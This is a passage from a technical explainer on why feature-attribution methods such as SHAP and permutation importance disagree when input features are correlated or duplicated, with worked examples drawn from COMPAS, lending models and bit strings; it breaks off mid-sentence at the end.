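# Correlated and redundant features as a cause of disagreement between model explanations

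## Why explanations disagree about correlated features

A feature attribution is a score for how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to a prediction. The inputs, or features, can be columns of a table, expression levels of genes or regions of an image. Many models are too complex to read directly, so a lender or a court that wants reasons for a prediction often gets a ranked list of attributions. These lists frequently conflict. The top features can differ between two accurate models that make the same prediction, or between two explanation methods applied to the same model. Correlation between features is one of the main causes. When two features carry much of the same information, a model can use either, and there is more than one defensible way to divide the credit between them.

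Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives an example from COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, both rate the same defendant high-risk. For XGBoost, prior convictions have the highest attribution score (0.38), followed by age (0.24). For logistic regression, age comes first (0.42), followed by prior convictions (0.29). The models are only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging 0.827 and 0.792 over the study's 24 datasets. Disagreement about features is common. Among pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, 35.4% disagreed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5 between their attributions.

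One explanation may rank age first while another ranks prior convictions first. People accumulate convictions over time, so the two features overlap as evidence, and if they are interchangeable, it matters little which ranks first. But one of them might predict reoffending only in these particular records, because of some quirk of local policing, and a model that relied on it would make errors elsewhere. The two lists of scores would look the same in either case, so they can't show whether the features are interchangeable or one is spurious.

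### What an attribution measures

An attribution method takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Averaging their absolute values over many inputs gives each feature's overall importance in the model. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write the value of feature $i$ as

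$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. With two features there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

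Suppose a lending model's average predicted risk of default is 0.30. Fixing an applicant's income alone moves the average to 0.50, fixing their debt alone moves it to 0.40, and fixing both moves it to 0.70. Income adds 0.20 when fixed first and 0.30 when fixed second, so its score is the average of the two, 0.25. Debt adds 0.10 when fixed first and 0.20 when fixed second, so its score is 0.15. The scores add up to 0.40, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

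The formula needs a value for $v$ when some features are missing, but a model cannot run without a value for every feature. Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing features independently of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that are likely given the known ones. The two can therefore differ when features are correlated.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature's values are scrambled across cases. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as the error after scrambling divided by the original error. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio describes only the model being tested, so a feature can score 2 even though another model, built on a correlated substitute, would have predicted just as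 well without it.

### Disagreement between methods, models and datasets

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how explanations of a fixed model differ between explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of one prediction, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. The data scientists looked at whether explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into metrics, the simplest being the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. They then ran six methods on the same models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for some defendants. In 86% of responses to a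 follow-up study, practitioners facing disagreements either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of that conflict is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient measures how steeply the output changes with a feature, whereas "gradient times input" multiplies that slope by the feature's value. Take the model $10x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradient is 10 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. The product is 1 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, and they would differ even if the features were uncorrelated. Krishna and colleagues found strong, consistent disagreement between these two methods.

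Disagreement between models under one method has a longer history. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. An analyst looking for the best linear regression on five variables out of 30 has about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, and no variable appears in all three. In Breiman's experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reported that the attributions of deep networks also change with seemingly inconsequential random choices during training.

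The models among which the effect appears form a Rashomon set. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues it is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ the loss (a measure of error), $Z$ the data, $f_{\text{ref}}$ a benchmark model, often the best in the class, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. Whether a model counts as equally good thus depends on the analyst's choice of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\epsilon$. The set also constrains only average error, so its members may predict differently for individual cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) has a separate term, "decision-basis multiplicity", for the narrower situation in the COMPAS example, where models predict the same class for the same input on the basis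 of different features. When training can return any of several such models, and they would behave differently on new kinds of data, the training procedure is underspecified.

Attributions can also differ because the data differ. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained well-performing models on growing subsets of five public datasets. The SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 samples and converged as the sample size grew. This kind of disagreement is sampling error, which more data reduces. But if a feature relates to a disease differently at two hospitals, more data will only make that difference clearer.

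Explanations can also disagree for reasons other than correlation. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, argue that two methods asking the same type of question about a model can differ for only two reasons: how they treat dependence between features, and how they treat interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They build on a classification of methods from *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024). Their account covers exactly computed scores, but in practice SHAP usually relies on random sampling, which adds noise. Hwang and colleagues ran one SHAP pipeline twice on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

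The flip between age and prior convictions in the COMPAS example is weak evidence that the two features are redundant, meaning that they carry some of the same information about the outcome. This is because Thackshanaramana attributes such conflicts mainly to the difference between tree-based and linear models, since only the trees can represent interactions.

### When two features are interchangeable

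Two features are interchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs and the outcome unchanged:

$$(X_i, X_j, X_{\text{rest}}, Y) \overset{d}{=} (X_j, X_i, X_{\text{rest}}, Y),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". If someone secretly exchanged the two column labels, no amount of data would reveal it. Statisticians use a condition of this form in the method of knockoffs, which adds an artificial copy of each feature to serve as a control. *Panning for Gold* (2016) proves that when a feature tells nothing about the outcome beyond what the other features tell, it can trade places with its copy without changing the joint distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) restates the requirement for swaps of one pair at a time.

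In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) simulated two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have a correlation of 0.75 and enter the outcome symmetrically. They independently trained five neural networks, which all fit well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on an outcome with a standard deviation of 4.91. At a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same value, the two features should receive equal scores. Four of the networks scored $x_2$ higher, while the network with the second-lowest error scored $x_1$ higher. Averaging the networks still gave unequal scores, 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that symmetric features make such reversals in ranking unavoidable among near-optimal models.

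Features can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. Herbinger and colleagues use a toy dataset in which $X_3$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $X_4$ is $X_3$ plus random noise of variance 1. The correlation between them is about 0.71, close to the 0.75 in the simulation by Laberge and colleagues. But swapping the two features would be immediately obvious, because a column of −1s and 1s would become a column of decimals.

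Two highly correlated features may not be interchangeable as predictors, because the correlation between them is calculated without the outcome. For example, household income and household spending rise together, and saving is the difference between them. If both have the same variance and their correlation is 0.98, income has a correlation of only 0.1 with saving and spending has a correlation of −0.1, yet together they determine saving exactly. Swapping their values would reverse the sign of saving. An analyst who dropped one column as a near-duplicate would lose almost all the information about the outcome.

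Interchangeable features are not always redundant. In the simulation by Laberge and colleagues, each symmetric feature contributes its own term to the outcome, so a model without one of them would lose accuracy. Swapping two features tests whether they play the same role, not whether the model needs both. Redundant features can fail this test, as with a temperature recorded in Celsius and again in Fahrenheit.

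Whether two features are redundant also depends on the population and the purpose. Two measurements that are redundant in one hospital's records may not be once a second hospital's records are added, because a joint distribution describes the cases from which the data came. Two features can be equally useful for predicting a disease, but if only one of them causes it, they are not equally useful to a doctor choosing a treatment.

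### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data but may not do so in other settings. A core feature has a relation to the outcome that holds in every setting where the model will be used. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature. A common example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the classifier can score well if it uses the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed over a lake.

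*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses this example, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the data was collected. The survey calls a correlation spurious when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. This definition also differs from one based on generalization. If waterbirds never left the water, a background detector would work everywhere, but it would still be a shortcut under the survey's definition.

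Researchers on language models also disagree about which correlations are spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions. One covers correlations that exist for no apparent reason, such as the link between the word "cat" and the label "contradiction" in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs. Another covers correlations that fail in new contexts. The strictest covers every correlation between a single word and a label, on the grounds that some context can always overturn it. "Amazing" is a genuine sign of a positive review but misleads a model when the writer is sarcastic, so its correlation with positive reviews is not spurious under the first definition but can be under the other two. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the first two definitions partly subjective because someone has to judge which correlations are genuine, or how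 much harm to generalization is too much.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) counted how 287 papers used the idea of spurious correlation. The most common meaning was failure to generalize (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and reliance on cues a human would not use (18%), with some papers counted more than once. When the explanations of two models differ, generalization is the meaning that can be tested most directly, provided there are data from more than one setting. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes such a test on policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Formal verification confirmed that the policies behaved identically in their original environment, although their attributions pointed to different features. Their behavior diverged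 when the environment changed.

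## Two identical columns: how models and explanation methods divide the credit

The simplest case of correlated features is a table that holds the same column twice. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is $y = x_1$. Consider the models

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2.$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, $f$ equals $y$ for every value of $a$. With $a = 1$ the model uses only the first column, and with $a = 0$ only the second. With $a = 3$ it triples the first column and subtracts twice the second, and its predictions are still perfect. The columns are interchangeable, because swapping them doesn't change the table, and redundant, because either one determines the outcome. If two explanations differ here, the cause must be the training procedure, which sets $a$, or the explanation method.

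### Which copy a trained model uses

Least squares picks the coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ that minimize the average squared error. Here that error is $(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2$, which is zero whenever the coefficients add up to 1, so there is no unique solution and the result depends on the software. R's standard regression function drops the second column, which amounts to $a = 1$. NumPy's least-squares routine returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is $a = \tfrac12$.

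Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, reaches coefficients that depend on their starting values. Because the columns are identical, each correction changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at $b_1 = 0.4$ and $b_2 = -0.2$ ends at $b_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 0.2$. Starting values are usually random, so a different random seed gives a different $a$.

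Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$ to the error. If the coefficients add up to 1, their squares sum to 1 when one column has all the weight and to $\tfrac12$ when the two columns share it equally, so ridge always splits the weight evenly. Both coefficients equal $1/(2+\lambda)$, which is less than a half because the penalty also shrinks their total.

The lasso penalizes absolute values instead, adding $\lambda(|b_1| + |b_2|)$. All non-negative splits with the same total now have the same penalty. The lasso rules out $a = 3$, where the absolute values add up to 5 instead of 1, but $a = 1$ and $a = 0.1$ are penalized equally, so the result depends on the solver. A common solver, coordinate descent, adjusts one coefficient at a time. Starting from zero, it sets $b_1$ to $1 - \lambda/2$, after which any nonzero $b_2$ would increase the penalty by more than it reduces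 the error. The first column therefore gets all the weight, and if the columns are swapped, the other one gets it. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and a small ridge component is enough to restore the equal split.

Models built from decision trees are not linear, but their predictions can also depend on the two columns to different degrees. Boosting methods such as XGBoost build trees in sequence, fitting each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. At every split, the algorithm chooses the column and cut-off that reduce the error most, so identical columns always tie. If the software breaks ties by column order, it chooses the same copy every time and the model never uses the other.

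Many practitioners train each tree on a random selection of the columns, so that both copies get used. Even then, the early trees matter most. Suppose each tree fits the current errors perfectly and the algorithm adds 30% of its output to the prediction, XGBoost's default. The first tree supplies 30% of the final prediction, the second 21% and the third about 15%. If those three trees happened to use the same copy, that copy gets most of the credit, and hundreds of later trees can do little to even it out.

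In a random forest, neither copy gets this head start. The forest trains its trees independently, each on the whole outcome, and averages them with equal weight. At each split it also considers only a random subset of the columns, so sometimes one copy is available and sometimes the other. Over hundreds of trees, the two copies are used in about the same number of splits. A boosted model and a forest trained on the same data may therefore predict equally well, even though one copy appears vital and the other useless in the boosted model, while both appear moderately important in the forest.

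### Four scores for the same columns

For a row where $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the model predicts 1. Its average prediction is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide.

For marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, fixing $x_1$ at 1 while $x_2$ varies around its mean of 0 gives $v(\{1\}) = a$, and likewise $v(\{2\}) = 1 - a$. The two-feature formula then gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(a - 0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - (1-a)\bigr) = a, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 - a.$$

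The scores reproduce the model's coefficients.

For conditional Shapley values, also called observational, either column reveals the other exactly, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Whichever column comes first gets the whole unit, so averaging the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for every $a$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in their recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two kinds of value agree only when features are independent. The even split $a = \tfrac12$ is a small exception, since both kinds then give each column a half.

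Permutation importance can be worked out in the same way. If $x_1'$ is the scrambled version of $x_1$, the squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - a x_1' - (1-a)x_1)^2\bigr] = a^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - x_1')^2\bigr] = 2a^2,$$

because the difference between two independent draws has variance 2. Scrambling $x_2$ gives $2(1-a)^2$. (The original error is zero, so the ratio that Fisher and colleagues use is undefined, and the increase in error has to serve instead.)

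The remaining test is to delete a column and retrain the model, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Deleting one of two identical columns doesn't make the predictions worse, because the new model uses the other copy.

| $a$ | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Error after scrambling $x_1$; $x_2$ | Error after deleting either column and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
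| 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 2; 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½; ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0; 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, −2 | ½, ½ | 18; 8 | 0 |

An analyst could easily misread several of these numbers. At $a = \tfrac12$, scrambling either column raises the error by 0.5, but scrambling both together raises it by 2, so the shared information looks less important than it is. Retraining gives each copy a score of zero, but deleting both would raise the error from 0 to 1. Removing every zero-score column in one pass would therefore lose all the table's information about the outcome.

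Retraining is still the most direct of the four tests for redundancy. If the retrained model performs as well without either column but worse without both, the two columns carry the same information. Deleting either the income or the spending column, which together determine saving, would make the model perform much worse. But retraining requires the training data and the means to train again, which an outside auditor rarely has. Marginal values require only the ability to run the model on a sample of inputs. Permutation importance also requires the outcomes, and conditional values require an estimate of how every set of features depends on every other.

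### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Most correlated features are not exact copies. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional values for a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

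The formula holds when the best guess of one feature from the other is a straight line, as it is for normally distributed features. Setting $\rho = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ recovers the even split. Now let the model be simply $f = x_1$, so that it ignores $x_2$ altogether. The scores become

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

Conditional Shapley values give the unused feature credit whenever $\rho$ and $x_2$ are nonzero. With $\rho = 0.8$, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the model predicts its average, 0, but $x_2$ gets a score of +0.8 and $x_1$ a score of −0.8. The scores differ because someone who knew only that $x_2$ was high would expect a high $x_1$, then lower that expectation on learning that $x_1$ was average. Marginal Shapley values are 0 for both features.

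### The dispute between marginal and conditional values

Researchers disagree about whether that credit is an error. Part of the confusion goes back to the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), that paper defined $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation but suggested approximating it with a marginal one, because conditional expectations are hard to compute. The software therefore computed a different quantity from the one defined in the theory.

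Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to fix the software. They argue that $v(S)$ should be the best guess of the model's prediction given only the features in $S$, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. This definition is appealing for the duplicate columns because, when $a = 0$, the marginal calculation gives $v(\{1\}) = 0$, even though knowing that $x_1 = 1$ is enough to know that the prediction is 1.

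The choice can matter a great deal. Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage default model with 28 features, many of them strongly dependent. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under their conditional method and lowered it the most under standard SHAP.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues instead that the software was right and the theory was wrong. It distinguishes a feature in the world from the number that enters the model. Features in the world may influence one another in unknown ways, but the model's inputs are causes of its output, and a person can change one input without changing the others. Under the standard mathematics of causal interventions, the expected output after such a change is the marginal expectation. In the paper's first example, $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact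 copy of $x_1$, with both columns taking the values 0 and 1 equally often. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the conditional values are ¼ for each column, even though the formula for $f$ does not contain $x_2$.

Aas and colleagues themselves write that a nonzero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd", and they list avoiding such scores among the virtues of Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues explain how conditional values can formally satisfy this rule and still give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Shapley's theorem guarantees a score of zero to a feature that never changes the value function $v$. In the conditional version, an unused copy does change $v$, because it carries information about the column that the model uses. The guarantee therefore applies to $v$, but most people who read an explanation want it to apply to the model $f$.

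The experiments in the two papers can't settle the question, because each measured accuracy by closeness to the values that the winning method is meant to estimate. In one simulation by Aas and colleagues, with a linear model and normally distributed features, every conditional method came closer than standard SHAP to the exact conditional values once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues found marginal values more accurate on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings. They measured accuracy by closeness to each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value.

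Rozenfeld agrees with Janzing and colleagues and explains where the conditional credit comes from. For $f = x_1$, a causal version of the Shapley value would give all the credit to $x_1$ if $x_1$ influenced $x_2$ in the world. If $x_2$ influenced $x_1$, it would give $\rho x_2$ to $x_2$ and the rest to $x_1$. The conditional scores are the average of these two answers. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation in both directions, and that nobody should use it for correlated features.

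That conclusion is too strong if conditional values measure information rather than cause. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a line of auditing research that takes this view. In redlining, lenders discriminate by neighborhood instead of by race. If a model uses only neighborhood, race would get a marginal score of zero, which is literally correct but not what the auditor wants to know.

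### Explaining the model or explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing between marginal and conditional values according to purpose. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional values suit someone using the model to learn about the process that produced the data.

Their example of the first purpose is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then set the top ten to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal Shapley values.

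This result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model of the log odds, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could better identify the largest changes. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone, which is often not true of a person's finances. Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values of any kind are a good guide to action. They give the one-feature model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone at $x = 1$ has a Shapley value of +2, which could be read as a reason to raise $x$, but the score is already at its maximum there and any change would lower it.

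For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal one. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When it drops a causal gene, that gene's marginal score is zero, but its conditional score still reflects its correlation with the genes the model kept.

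This advantage is limited to drawing up a list of candidates. Conditional values also give credit to genes that have no effect and only correlate with a causal one, so a laboratory would still have to test the candidates. Biologists who plan to rank genes can get much of the same benefit by changing the model instead. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, the model spread its weight over correlated genes, and marginal values spread the credit too.

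Chen and colleagues also explained a model's predictions using a feature that the model lacked. The model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in an American health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero, and adding it to the explanation lowered the relative importance of the other features. They suggest that this approach could expose a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its builders left out, though they acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

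### Objections to both kinds of value

Kumar and colleagues think that both kinds have serious faults. Conditional values are hard to estimate, since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets and each subset needs its own conditional distribution. They also depend on which columns the analyst decides to count. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $f = A \cdot B$, each with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. Knowing one feature leaves the expected prediction at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets ½. Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$, as a third scored feature. By the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive, $A$ gets ⅔ while $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. The combined share of the copies has fallen from ½ to ⅓, although the model's predictions are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that if $B$ were a sensitive feature and $C$ a harmless-looking copy, two fairness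 audits of one model could reach different numbers only because one scored $C$ and the other didn't.

Causal knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant by Frye and colleagues that gives all the credit to the original when the analyst knows which column is the copy. The scores then depend heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs about the features, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

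Critics object to marginal values because computing them requires running the model on inputs that cannot occur. Rozenfeld, who supports marginal values, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them can be arbitrary. Developers can also make that output deliberately misleading. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination.

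The duplicate columns are the extreme case of this problem. The number $a$ affects the output only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and they never do. Marginal scores of 3 and −2 for the two columns accurately describe the formula, but not the model's behavior while the columns stay identical.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the causal reading of marginal values without the impossible inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features by intervention, as the marginal approach does, but averages only over inputs inside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where real data lie:

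$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

The symbol $do$ marks an intervention. In practice, a second model, trained to tell realistic inputs from artificial ones, classifies inputs as inside or outside the region. Taufiq and colleagues show that changing a model's outputs outside the region cannot affect the scores, which defeats the kind of attack that Slack and colleagues described. They also report that the scores are much less sensitive to correlations between features than conditional values are.

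For near-identical columns, however, the improvement disappears. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is a narrow band around the line $x_1 = x_2$, then fixing $x_1$ at 1 leaves only values of $x_2$ close to 1, so $v(\{1\})$ is close to 1 and the scores approach (½, ½) as the band narrows. No refinement of the method could avoid this, because all the models in the family are the same function on realistic inputs, and a score that uses only those inputs must be the same for all of them. An explanation can therefore reveal $a$ only if it also uses unrealistic inputs.

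### A score that gives duplicates no credit

Some researchers would rather give a copy nothing than divide the credit. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, propose a score for how much a feature adds to what its close relatives already reveal about the model's output. For feature $i$, let $\Phi(i)$ be a small set of features that depend strongly on it, and let $Q$ be the model's output. The score is

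$$C_i = \frac{2\,I(Q; X_i \mid X_{\Phi(i)})}{I(Q; X_i \mid X_{\Phi(i)}) + I(Q; X_i, X_{\Phi(i)})}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is the information in $X_i$ that its neighbors lack. The denominator adds the information in the whole group, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose $x_1$ takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, so that each column carries one bit of information about the output. If $\Phi(2)$ contains $x_1$, the copy adds no information beyond that bit, so it scores 0. Sengupta and colleagues prove that any feature fully determined by its neighbors scores 0, which would apply to a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

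But $x_1$ is also a copy of $x_2$. If each column is in the other's neighborhood, both score 0, and the ranking omits the only information that matters. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that statistical dependence alone cannot identify the original. Someone has to supply an ordering or score the columns as a group. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which also describes MCIR, says that the total importance of weather-driven energy demand stays stable when equivalent features are added to the data. But if exact copies were in each other's neighborhoods, that total would fall to zero.

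Like the retraining test, the score gives zero to each of two copies, but it requires no retraining. It needs good estimates of conditional information, which are hard to get when the neighborhood is large. In experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, the method had its clearest advantage when they planted near-duplicates in the data, and its results on real datasets were mixed. Like conditional Shapley values, the score depends only on how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, so it can't distinguish a model that uses the first column from one that uses the second.

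### When the copies come apart

Whether that distinction matters depends on whether the columns will stay identical. Suppose they are readings from two sensors, and that in a new setting the second sensor fails and returns random noise with the same mean and variance, while the outcome still equals $x_1$. The model's error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - a x_1 - (1-a)x_2)^2\bigr] = 2(1-a)^2.$$

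This is the same as the error from scrambling $x_2$ in the original data, because scrambling a column simulates the loss of its connection to all other variables. A model with $a = 1$ is unaffected, while a model with $a = 0$ has an error of 2, twice that of always guessing the average. Marginal Shapley values would have shown the difference between these models in advance, whereas conditional values would have been (½, ½) for both.

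If the first sensor fails instead and the outcome follows $x_2$, the error is $2a^2$ and the safe model becomes the bad one. In the original table, "the outcome equals $x_1$" and "the outcome equals $x_2$" are equivalent, so no calculation on that table can show which column is core and which is spurious. A marginal score shows how much a model relies on each column. To learn which column will fail, an analyst needs to know how the columns were produced or have data in which they differ.

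## Bit strings: interchangeable in one dataset, not in a larger one

Columns that are identical in a small table may be copies of each other, or they may differ once more rows are added. *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution Explainable AI* (Hinns, Fan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sets of five-bit strings, each string labeled positive or negative. The smaller set, D1, has eight strings. D2 contains those eight and four more.

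| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| In D1 and D2 | 01101, 11101, 11111, 01111 | 00000, 00010, 10010, 10000 |
| Only in D2 | 01001, 11100 | 00001, 10111 |

In D1, bits 2, 3 and 5 are 1 in every positive string and 0 in every negative one, so a model can classify all eight strings correctly by reading any one of them. Bits 1 and 4 are useless, because each of their four combinations occurs once in each class. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) uses the term Markov boundary for a minimal set of features that contains all the information about an outcome. The label in D1 has three Markov boundaries, each a single bit.

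In D2, bit 2 still matches the label in all 12 strings, but bit 3 matches it in only 10 and bit 5 in only 9. The bits are no longer interchangeable, because swapping bits 2 and 3 would turn 01001 into 00101, which is not in D2.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that one explanation remains. This is true if rules can use only one bit, but more complicated rules also fit D2. The strings 11111 and 10111 differ only in bit 2 and have different labels, so any rule that fits D2 must use bit 2, but it can use other bits too. For example, the rule "bit 2 is 1, and so is bit 3 or bit 5" classifies all 12 strings in D2 correctly. It disagrees with the rule that uses only bit 2 about 01000, which isn't in D2. D2 lacks 20 of the 32 possible strings, and a rule can give each of those either label, so $2^{20}$ rules (about a million) fit D2.

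### Two factories with the same records

Suppose the strings describe machine parts, and a positive label means the part broke. In factory A, a sensor detects cracks, cracked parts always break, and the software saves the sensor's reading in columns 2, 3 and 5. In factory B, only column 2 comes from the sensor. Column 3 records whether the night shift made the part, and column 5 records which of two machines made it. The night shift always used the same machine and happened to receive all the bad metal, so its parts all cracked and the day shift's parts did not.

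Both factories produce each of the eight strings in D1 equally often. A model can safely use any of the three columns in factory A, but in factory B a model that uses column 3 will do no better than guessing once metal, shifts and machines are assigned at random.

No calculation on these records can determine which factory they came from. Take any procedure that reads $n$ labeled strings and answers "copies" or "coincidence". It could compute Shapley values, retrain models or use a method that nobody has invented yet. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers "copies" for factory A, which is correct. Records from factory B have the same distribution, so the procedure also answers "copies" for them with probability $p$, which is wrong. Its chances of being right are therefore $p$ for factory A and $1-p$ for factory B, and

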